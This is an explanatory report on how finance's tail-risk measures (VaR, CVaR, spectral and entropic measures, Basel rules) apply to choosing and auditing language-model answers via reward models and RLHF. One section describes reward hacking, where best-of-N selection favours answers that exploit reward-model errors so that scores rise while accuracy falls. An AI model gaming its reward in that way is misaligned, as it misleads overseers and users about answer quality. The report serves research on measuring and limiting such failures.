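# Tail-risk measures from finance for selecting and auditing AI outputs

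## Average scores, bad tails and the measures banks use

Tail-risk measures are statistics that describe only the worst part of a range of outcomes. Bank supervisors have used them since the 1990s to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. More recently, AI researchers have used them to choose between a language model's answers or to train the model. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and its *policy* is the probability it gives to each possible answer. Most methods for picking or improving answers use an average score, which can be high even when a small share of the answers is dangerous.

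### Scores learned from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore have a language model produce two answers to a prompt and ask a person to mark the better one. They use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score (higher is better). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a score. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

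The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma$ of the preferred answer's lead over all pairs. For a single pair, this loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind.

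The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the comparisons do not determine their overall level. Adding five to every score would fit the data equally well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point about the whole approach in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3 therefore does not mean "acceptable", and anyone who wants to set a minimum acceptable score or pool scores across prompts has to fix the level some other way. The standard fit also assumes that all raters share one set of preferences. It treats disagreement as noise around a common score, which is a problem if the minority has noticed something the majority missed.

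### Picking and training on the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which needs no further training of the language model. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques.

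In best-of-N selection, a larger N makes the choice of answer depend more on the reward model. At N = 1 the score has no effect. At large N the selected answer tends to be unusual and to have an unusually high score, and some answers score high only because of errors in the reward model. Exploiting these errors to raise the score without improving the answer is called reward hacking, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, find that plain best-of-N remains vulnerable to it. In an experiment in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), three language models attempted grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and a reward model picked among N attempts. As N grew, the score of the picked answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Accuracy could be measured because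 maths problems have an answer key, but open-ended prompts have none, so anyone watching only the score would miss such a decline.

Training from human feedback builds the preference for high scores into the model itself. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this step. The expectation is the average reward over prompts and over the answers the model gives to them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new policy has moved: it is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. It is zero when nothing has changed, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, training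 can carry the policy far from its starting point and into the reward model's weak spots.

The objective's exact solution is a policy that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 1$, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7. An answer with a terrible score becomes rarer but never impossible, and a harmful answer that the reward model overrates can become more common. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference but does not separately limit how bad the rare failures are.

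This kind of training is now one of several stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

One refinement, Safe RLHF, scores harm separately. It trains a cost model to score how harmful an answer is (higher is worse), then maximises average reward subject to a ceiling on average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that a ceiling on the average guarantees nothing about the tail. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses offset harmful ones. Suppose one model's answers all have a cost of 1, while another's have a cost of 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining case. Both models average 1, so both meet a ceiling of 1.

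### Quantiles, VaR and CVaR

To tell those two models apart one needs a number that depends on where the bad outcomes sit. The building block is the quantile. For an uncertain outcome $Z$, let $F(z)$ be the probability that $Z$ is at most $z$. The $q$-quantile is the smallest value at which that probability reaches $q$:

$$Q_Z(q) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge q\}.$$

The 0.5-quantile, for instance, is a median.

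Value at risk (VaR) is the quantile that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of that worst fraction. For rewards $R$ the worst outcomes are the lowest, so

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = Q_R(\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Q_R(q)\,dq.$$

For costs $C$ they are the highest, so

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = Q_C(1-\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_C(q)\,dq.$$

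Papers and regulations differ in whether their formulas treat low or high values as the bad outcomes. In this report, α is the fraction of worst outcomes and CVaR is their average, whether those outcomes are low rewards or high costs. A good model has a high CVaR of reward and a low CVaR of cost. Bank rules quote the confidence level, 1 − α, so a bank's 97.5% corresponds to α = 0.025.

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst outcome. For the two models above, CVaR of cost at α = 0.01 is 1 for the steady model and 100 for the erratic one. VaR at the same level is 1 for the steady model and 0 for the erratic one, because 99% of the erratic model's answers have zero cost and VaR is the cost at exactly that percentile. VaR therefore makes the erratic model look safer, despite its occasional disasters.

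Training methods often use an equivalent form of CVaR. For rewards, Liu, Wu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and the formula penalizes every shortfall below it. VaR is a value of $\eta$ that maximizes the formula. This form is useful in practice because a training algorithm can adjust the threshold and the model together.

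CVaR and the mean are both spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all quantiles in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. The entropic value, an alternative outside this family, penalises bad outcomes exponentially.

### Two answers and ten raters

Ten raters score two answers to the same question. Answer A gets a 9 from nine of them and a 1 from the tenth. Answer B gets an 8 from all ten.

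| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2 | 8 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 | 8 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | 8 | B |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 9 | 8 | A |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | 8 | B |

A has the higher mean. The worst tenth of A's ratings is the single 1, so at α = 0.1 A's CVaR is 1 and B's is 8. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of A's ratings is the 1 and one of the 9s, which average 5, so B still scores higher. For any α of at least 0.1, A's CVaR is $9 - 0.8/\alpha$, which reaches 8 at α = 0.8. A therefore scores higher than B only when the average covers more than the worst four fifths of the ratings.

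VaR is less consistent. It ranks B higher at α = 0.1 but A higher at α = 0.2, because the 0.2-quantile of A's ratings is 9. That quantile would still be 9 if the unhappy rater had given A a rating of −1,000.

Coarse ratings can also make a common definition of CVaR give the wrong value. Many papers, including one by Liu, Wu and colleagues, define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. This agrees with the integral when scores are finely graded. Here, however, the VaR of A at α = 0.2 is 9 and every rating is at or below 9, so this definition gives the plain mean of 8.2 instead of the correct value of 5. An auditor checking a CVaR computed from a five-star scale or a pass/fail judge should ask which definition the code uses.

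Whether B is the better choice depends on why the tenth rater gave A a 1. Suppose the question was about medicine, and nine raters liked A's clear explanation but the tenth, a pharmacist, saw that it recommended a fatal dose. The mean then gives too little weight to the only rating that mattered. If the tenth rater instead clicked the wrong button, CVaR at α = 0.1 bases A's score entirely on that mistake, because the worst tenth of ten ratings is one rating. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the ten numbers came from ten separate answers by one model, or from ten different prompts, though the tail would then mean something else.

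### Why banks measure tails

Many banks hold a *trading book*, a portfolio of assets such as bonds, shares and currencies that they trade for short-term profit. Regulators make banks hold a minimum amount of capital, the bank's own funds, to absorb losses when prices move against them. An average is little use for setting that minimum, because a trading desk can make money on an average day and still need capital to cover its losses on bad days.

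The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, issued its first capital rules for market risk in 1996. Its short public guide, *The market risk framework* (2019), describes VaR as the worst expected loss over a given period at a chosen confidence level. The capital requirement was based on VaR until the financial crisis of 2007-09, when the required capital was not enough to absorb the losses, as the Committee conceded in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013).

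VaR was partly at fault. At a 99% confidence level, it ignores any loss with less than a 1% chance of occurring. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) says this gave banks a perverse incentive to hold positions that looked low-risk in normal conditions but carried large tail risks. For example, a position that earns a small fee on 995 days out of 1,000 and loses a fortune on the other five follows the same pattern as the erratic model, yet measured on its own, its 99% VaR shows no loss.

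The Basel Committee's first fix, in July 2009, added a second VaR computed for stressed markets, but this still left out all losses beyond the 1% point. In 2012 the Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, its name for CVaR. Its January 2016 standard made the change and lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. The explanatory note describes expected shortfall at 97.5% as roughly equivalent to VaR at 99%, and for normally distributed losses the two are very close, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. When extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution, expected shortfall is the larger of the two. Under the Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, banks that use their own models must compute expected shortfall every day and calibrate it to a period of stress, the worst twelve months for their portfolio in a history going back at least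 to 2007. They must also backtest their risk estimates by comparing them with the losses that follow.

Adoption has been slow. The European Commission moved the European Union's start date to 1 January 2027 (*Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential requirements*, 2025). In June 2026 it also adopted temporary relief, because it expected some other major jurisdictions to start even later (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements*, 2026). Much of what supervisors have learned about checking tail estimates against events therefore comes from VaR, which they decided to replace.

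Tail measures also have different uses in banking and AI. A bank uses expected shortfall to size a reserve, while someone who selects an AI answer by CVaR uses it to decide what a user will see. The losses a bank estimates are sums of money that soon show up in its accounts, but the scores used to select an AI answer may come from a mistaken model, and no reserve covers a bad pick. Whether tail measures are a sound basis for selecting outputs is therefore an open question, however well they serve banks. What bank supervision teaches about auditing tails is a separate question. It matters even to developers who never select outputs by CVaR, because they may still claim that their model rarely does serious harm, and somebody has to check that claim.

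## Defining the distribution to be measured

CVaR averages the worst outcomes of a distribution, and a language model's outputs can be described by several distributions. Answers to one prompt vary from draw to draw, prompts vary in difficulty, and people disagree about the same answer. The worst 1% is a different set of events in each case. Nobody can check a claim that "CVaR at α = 0.01 is acceptable" without knowing what varies and what stays fixed.

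### What can vary

The narrowest choice of distribution is repeated samples for one prompt. A language model generates text partly at random, so 999 answers may give the correct drug dose and one may give a dangerous dose. The tail then comes from chance in sampling, and sampling several answers and choosing among them may help.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt does not help if the model gets the dose of one rare drug wrong every time. The answers hardly vary, so the worst 1% are about as bad as the average, and the failure shows up only in a distribution across prompts. That distribution depends on who chose the prompts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model in three rounds and, from the second round on, added prompts that researchers had found by deliberately provoking harmful answers. For the same model, the worst 1% of answers to a prompt set that includes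 such prompts can be far worse than the worst 1% in ordinary traffic.

Raters are another source of variation. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers, holds the prompt and the answer fixed and treats satisfaction as varying from user to user, so the tail consists of the least satisfied users.

The score itself may also be wrong. An ensemble of reward models gives a spread of scores for one answer, and so does a single reward model if someone rewords the answer without changing its meaning. This spread is an imperfect substitute for human disagreement. Zou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the two, but they differed widely on some answers. Five raters gave identical scores to a correct answer to a riddle about overtaking a runner, while the reward model's scores varied with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across rewordings.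 For a probability calculation that broke off before the final number, the raters' scores had a standard deviation of 1.6, while the reward model's scores barely changed. A better reward model would have fixed the riddle's scores without reducing disagreement among raters.

Finally, the distribution can cover the total harm over a deployment. Suppose a model answers a million questions a month, and each answer has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm. The expected number of harmful answers is 10, and in about 99 months out of 100 there are at most 18. A shared flaw that causes 1,000 harmful answers in one month out of 100, and none in the rest, has the same average. A test that scores answers one at a time could give the same result in both cases. A bank's expected shortfall resembles a measure of total harm, since it covers the combined loss on a portfolio over a set period.

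### What the main methods measure

Risk-averse fine-tuning trains a model on its worst outputs. Liu and colleagues, in their work on risk-conditioned fine-tuning, write its objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big], \qquad G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $Y$ is an answer that the policy draws for prompt $x$. The formula computes a CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts. The variable $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. An answer with a decent reward can therefore land in the tail because the new policy gives it much more often than the old one did.

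Liu and colleagues attribute this objective to Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, but the algorithm in that paper pools prompts in practice. It draws only one completion for each sampled prompt, so there is no within-prompt tail to measure. Once training is under way, it updates the model only on the completions with the lowest returns in the whole batch. The headline results use a different definition again. For film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues report the average sentiment of completions for prompts whose own text scored −2.5 or lower. This is an ordinary mean over a hard subset of prompts, so it excludes any rare terrible completion of an easy prompt.

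DARC also measures risk over one distribution in its method and another in its results. It picks answers by their risk across raters, but the CVaR it reports is over the worst 10% of prompts. If each prompt's outcome is the average of its ratings, an answer that a minority of raters hates can still score well enough to keep its prompt out of that 10%.

RAD, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, compares the new policy's costs with those of the reference policy, quantile by quantile. It pools costs over prompts and answers throughout. Pooling helps in practice because RAD draws only two answers per prompt during training. That is far too few to estimate the worst tenth of answers to a prompt reliably, but thousands of pooled answers give usable quantiles.

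### Per-prompt and pooled CVaR

Suppose half of a model's prompts are easy and its answers to them always score 9. The other half are hard, and its answers score 3 or 5 with equal chance. The mean score is 6.5.

At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 9 for an easy prompt and 3 for a hard prompt, so the average per-prompt CVaR is 6. Pooling all the answers first gives a CVaR of 4, because the worst half consists entirely of answers to hard prompts. Taking the CVaR of the per-prompt CVaRs across prompts gives 3. All three values can legitimately be called the same model's "CVaR at 0.5".

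For rewards, the average per-prompt CVaR can never be lower than the pooled CVaR. The trial-threshold form of CVaR from the previous section gives a short proof:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\eta_x}\Big\{\eta_x-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta_x-R)_+\mid x\big]\Big\}\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(z)_+$ means $\max(z,0)$. The left side is maximized over a separate threshold for each prompt and the right side over a single threshold for all prompts, so the left side is at least as large. For costs the inequality reverses. Either way, a developer who reports the average per-prompt figure will show a tail that looks at least as good as the pooled one.

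The average per-prompt CVaR protects a user against an unlucky draw. It gives little protection to a user who asks a question the model always gets wrong, because it averages over prompts, and good results on common questions offset that failure. The pooled CVaR reflects such questions, but it also depends on how common they are. If only a tenth of the prompts were hard, the worst half of all answers would include many 9s, and the pooled CVaR would rise from 4 to 8 with no change in the model.

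### Arbitrary offsets between prompts

Pooling scores from different prompts to measure a tail also requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but pairwise comparisons leave a constant offset in each prompt's scores undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that these offsets never change a best-of-N pick but can change choices that pool prompts.

We can see the effect on CVaR by comparing the model above, P, with a second model, Q, whose answers always score 8 on easy prompts and 5 on hard ones. We then add 10 to every score on a hard prompt, a change that comparing answers to the same prompt could not rule out.

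| Measure (α = 0.5) | P | Q | P, after adding 10 | Q, after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Average per-prompt CVaR | 6 | 6.5 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Pooled CVaR | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

The mean and the average per-prompt CVaR rise by 5 for both models, so neither comparison changes. But P now has a better pooled CVaR than Q, reversing the earlier result, because the tail now contains the easy prompts instead of the hard ones. Improving P's answers to hard prompts would now not raise its pooled CVaR.

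Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the size of such offsets in real reward models as the share of variation in scores that lay between prompts. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, it was 34% to 64% for six reward models, against roughly zero for human ratings of the same answers. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of answers on part of the older HelpSteer dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. An auditor who takes a VaR threshold from one set of prompts and applies it to another should therefore expect the share of answers beyond it to change.

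The offsets may still carry useful information. The same study removed them by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of separately generated reference answers. When it then selected the top-scoring 30% of all answers, their human helpfulness ratings were lower than with the offsets left in. This held for all six models, with drops of 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for a model trained only on pairwise comparisons, so its offsets evidently held useful information about which prompts had good answers, even though its training loss did not determine them. The test covered only the helpfulness of the best 30% of answers, so it does not show whether offsets help find the most harmful 1%.

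### Putting scores on a common scale

One remedy is to train on ratings instead of comparisons. If $r_j$ and $h_j$ are the reward and the human rating of answer $j$ to a prompt, and $e_j = r_j - h_j$ is the error, the average squared error over $n$ answers splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not affect the first part but changes the second, which ties the prompt's average reward to its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the second part. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with it selected answers rated 0.12 points higher across prompts. The model trained without it ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a standard benchmark, which tests only such rankings,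 would have favoured the model that was worse for pooled use.

Ratings can also come from users' behaviour. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted users' follow-up messages in real conversations into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained a reward model to predict the level. Its score is the expected level, so all prompts share a scale from 1 to 4. The scale measures satisfaction, which is a poor guide to harm when a user wanted something harmful. Users often complained when a model rightly refused a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels out of about 186,000. Without that correction, their smaller model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90% to 29%. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, WildReward selected answers across prompts about as well as the other reward models.

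For harm in particular, Safe RLHF's cost model has a fixed zero. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, and they also mark which of two answers is more harmful. If $y_1$ is the more harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big).$$

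Dai and colleagues interpret the last two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Adding the same constant to every cost now changes these terms. For a safe answer with a cost of −1, the label term is 0.3, and adding 10 to the cost raises the term to 9.

It is unclear whether RAD has this anchor. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset RAD uses, describes a cost model with safe/unsafe terms. Chittepu and colleagues say they train theirs with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, which lacks these terms, but also say they follow Safe RLHF's procedure, which includes them. The anchor matters because RAD's quantiles pool costs from different prompts. Without it, the cost model's training loss would not prevent arbitrary offsets between prompts from determining which answers fall in the tail.

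Even with the anchor, the ranking term can put answers on the wrong side of the safety boundary. Five answers to a prompt make ten pairs but have only five safety labels. In a toy calculation in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), about five answers are enough to give an answer labelled safe a best-fitting cost of roughly +0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

A more serious limitation for CVaR is that the labels determine where zero falls on the cost scale but provide little information about the size of a cost. Under the label term, a cost of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% probability that an annotator calls the answer unsafe, and a cost of 10 to 99.995%, so annotators would almost always give both answers the same label. Comparisons can separate two answers to the same prompt, but they cannot establish that an insult with a cost of 10 is as bad as bomb-building instructions with a cost of 10. CVaR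 averages these costs as if they were comparable.

An absolute harm scale would define its levels by consequences, such as offence, financial loss, injury and death, and apply the same levels to every prompt. Raters need practice to use such a scale consistently. For their 0-to-10 satisfaction ratings, Zou and colleagues gave raters example answers for representative scores and had them rate a shared practice set first. The distances between levels also need to be justified, because CVaR depends on whether a death counts as twice as bad as an injury or a thousand times as bad. VaR depends only on the order of the levels.

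Banks mostly avoid these problems because trading losses are measured in money. Zero means that a position neither gained nor lost, a loss of $2 million is twice a loss of $1 million, and losses on bonds and currencies can be added together. Banks do have to estimate prices for assets that rarely trade, but if someone added $10 million to every result of one trading desk, the accounts would no longer match the cash. Reward-model scores can't be checked against cash, but an auditor comparing two models by pooled CVaR can at least subtract from each score the average score of a fixed set of reference answers to the same prompt, then recalculate CVaR. If the models swap places, the ranking depends on the offsets, and the developer needs human ratings or safety labels to justify those offsets.

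## Choosing a risk measure

Once the distribution is settled, someone still has to choose a measure that reduces it to a number. The mean, VaR and CVaR do not all rank the two ten-rater answers the same way, so this choice can determine which answer a user reads. Financial mathematicians have tried to narrow the choice by listing properties that any sensible measure should have.

### Four axioms

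Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four such properties and called a measure *coherent* if it has them all. For uncertain costs $C$ and $D$ and a risk measure $\rho$, they are:

- Monotonicity: if $C$ is never higher than $D$, then $\rho(C) \le \rho(D)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost $m$ adds exactly $m$ to the risk, so $\rho(C+m) = \rho(C)+m$.
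- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda C) = \lambda\rho(C)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(C+D) \le \rho(C)+\rho(D)$.

The axioms make most sense if $\rho$ is the capital a bank must hold. An extra loss of $1 million that is certain to occur then requires $1 million more capital. Subadditivity lets a bank manage its trading desks separately, because if each desk stays within its own limit, the bank's total risk cannot exceed the sum of the limits (Föllmer and Schied, 2008, *Convex and coherent risk measures*).

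VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) gives a simple way to construct a counterexample from two bad events that each have a probability below α, but where the chance of at least one is above α. For example, two independent loans could each have a 4% chance of losing 100, with α = 0.05.

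| Measure (α = 0.05) | Each loan | Sum of the two | Both loans in one portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all costs at or above VaR | 4 | 8 | 102 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103 |

Each loan has a VaR of zero because it defaults less than 5% of the time. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the portfolio's VaR is 100. If two desks each held one of these loans, neither desk's figures would show the bank's risk.

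The middle row is the common shortcut for CVaR that gave the wrong value for coarse ratings. It also fails subadditivity. Acerbi (2001) notes in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* that it is coherent only under conditions such as a continuous distribution. Confusingly, he calls the shortcut CVaR and the integral "expected shortfall".

The choice of risk measure matters little if outcomes follow a normal distribution. VaR, CVaR and every other spectral measure then equal the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, so if two options have the same mean, they all rank the one with less spread as less risky. The measures can rank options differently when the distributions have different shapes, for example when one model is harmless 99 times out of 100 and disastrous once.

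### Weighting the quantiles

CVaR is one of many coherent measures. Acerbi looked at all weighted averages of quantiles, which for rewards have the form

$$M_\varphi(R) = \int_0^1 \varphi(q)\,Q_R(q)\,dq.$$

The function $\varphi$, called the *spectrum*, gives the weight on each quantile. Acerbi proved that the weighted average is a coherent risk measure if and only if the weights are never negative, never increase from worse outcomes to better ones, and integrate to one. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones.

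The choice of spectrum can determine which answer is selected. In the ten-rater example, nine raters gave answer A a 9 and the tenth gave it a 1, while all ten gave answer B an 8. If $W$ is the total weight a spectrum places on the worst tenth of outcomes, A's value is $9 - 8W$ and B's is 8, so A wins only if $W$ is below one eighth. The plain mean already gives the tenth rater a weight of one tenth, so a spectrum only slightly more cautious than the mean can select B.

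| Measure | Weight on quantile $q$ | A beats B when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1$ | always |
| CVaR | $1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$, then 0 | $\alpha > 0.8$ |
| Mean-CVaR mixture, α = 0.1 | $w + (1-w)/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$, then $w$ | $w > 0.97$ |
| Exponential spectrum | $k e^{-kq}/(1-e^{-k})$ | $k < 0.52$ |
| Wang spectrum | $e^{-a\Phi^{-1}(q)-a^2/2}$ | $a < 0.13$ |

The mixture gives a weight of $w$ to the mean and the rest to CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, use it, among other spectra, to avoid CVaR's "Blindness to Success", where a learner that maximises CVaR gets no credit for improving anything outside the tail. CFA Institute's *Are spectral risk measures respectable enough* (2014) points out that CVaR weights all outcomes inside the tail equally, so it is neutral between a tail of steady moderate losses and one that mixes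 small losses with a catastrophe. The exponential spectrum has neither feature, since its weights fall smoothly from the worst outcome to the best.

In the Wang spectrum, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The spectrum follows from the insurance-pricing method in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*. The method shifts the mean of a normal distribution by $a$ standard deviations in the bad direction without changing the spread, which makes $a$ easy to interpret. The Wang weight that Chittepu and colleagues print for RAD is different and does not integrate to one; with their parameter set to 1, it integrates to about 4.8. This constant does not affect how two models rank under the same weight, but it inflates the resulting figure relative to those from other spectra.

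Acerbi concludes that financial arguments alone give no reason to prefer one spectrum over another, and that the spectrum represents the investor's own attitude to risk. Applying a spectrum to AI outputs also raises the questions of whose attitude it should represent and whether any aversion to risk is justified.

### CVaR as an optimisation and as a worst case

The trial-threshold formula for CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. For costs it reads

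$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

To see why it works, suppose we raise the threshold $\eta$ slightly. The first term grows by the same amount, and the second shrinks by that amount times $P(C>\eta)/\alpha$. For a continuous distribution, the two changes cancel when $P(C>\eta)=\alpha$, which makes $\eta$ the VaR. The two terms then add up to the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst $\alpha$ of cases, which is the CVaR.

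Rockafellar and Uryasev show that minimising over the threshold and the decision together yields the decision with the lowest CVaR. With a finite sample, the expectation becomes a sample average, and the formula handles the tied ratings that cause problems for the shortcut. If the loss is also a convex function of the decision, as it is for a portfolio, the problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one. VaR computed from scenarios can have many local minima that are not global. A language model's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so training can still use the formula but without that guarantee.

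CVaR also has a *dual* form, which describes it as a worst case. Let $P$ be the original distribution and $Q$ any reweighting of it. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] \;:\; Q(z) \le P(z)/\alpha \text{ for every outcome } z\Big\}.$$

CVaR is the lowest average that changing the probabilities can produce, provided no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. At α = 0.2, each of the ten raters' weights can rise from 10% to at most 50%. The worst reweighting for answer A puts 50% on the rater who gave it a 1 and 50% on raters who gave it a 9, for an average of 5.

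Suppose the unhappy rater belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the panel but might make up as much as half of the users. The panel could then underrepresent that group by a factor of five, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average satisfaction if it does. Reweighting can only multiply probabilities, so CVaR can't account for a fatal dose that no rater on the panel noticed, whatever the value of α.

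### The entropic value

A hard cap on reweighting is not the only option. The entropic value lets any outcome become more likely but charges for the change. For rewards and a parameter $\beta > 0$,

$$V_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big] = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

Zou and colleagues, who use the entropic value to choose between answers in DARC, prove the second equality. Training also uses the KL divergence, or relative entropy, to keep a model close to its reference policy. The minimising $Q$ is each outcome's probability multiplied by $e^{-\beta R}$ and rescaled. This shifts weight towards low rewards, whereas the trained policy shifts weight towards high ones. As β approaches zero, the entropic value approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst outcome.

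For answer A at β = 1, putting all the weight on the unhappy rater gives an average of 1 and a penalty of $\log 10$, or 2.30. The total is 3.30, which matches the exact minimum to two decimals. All of B's ratings are 8, so its entropic value is 8 for every β. A has the higher entropic value only when β is below about 0.06.

The entropic value is not coherent, because it lacks positive homogeneity. Multiplying every reward by $\lambda$ gives $V_\beta(\lambda R) = \lambda V_{\lambda\beta}(R)$, so multiplying the scores by ten affects the choice in the same way as multiplying β by ten. At β = 0.05, A beats B by 8.04 to 8. If the ratings are converted from a 10-point to a 100-point scale and β stays the same, B wins by 80 to 53.

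The entropic value does belong to the wider class of *convex* risk measures, which Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, introduced as an extension of the coherent ones. A convex measure need not scale with size. It must only satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance and

$$\rho(\lambda C + (1-\lambda)D) \le \lambda\rho(C) + (1-\lambda)\rho(D), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

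so that splitting money between two investments is never riskier than the average of their separate risks. The dual forms make the difference visible. Under regularity conditions, every convex measure is a worst case over reweightings, each with its own penalty. For a coherent measure the penalty is either zero or infinite, as with CVaR's cap. Relative entropy rises gradually.

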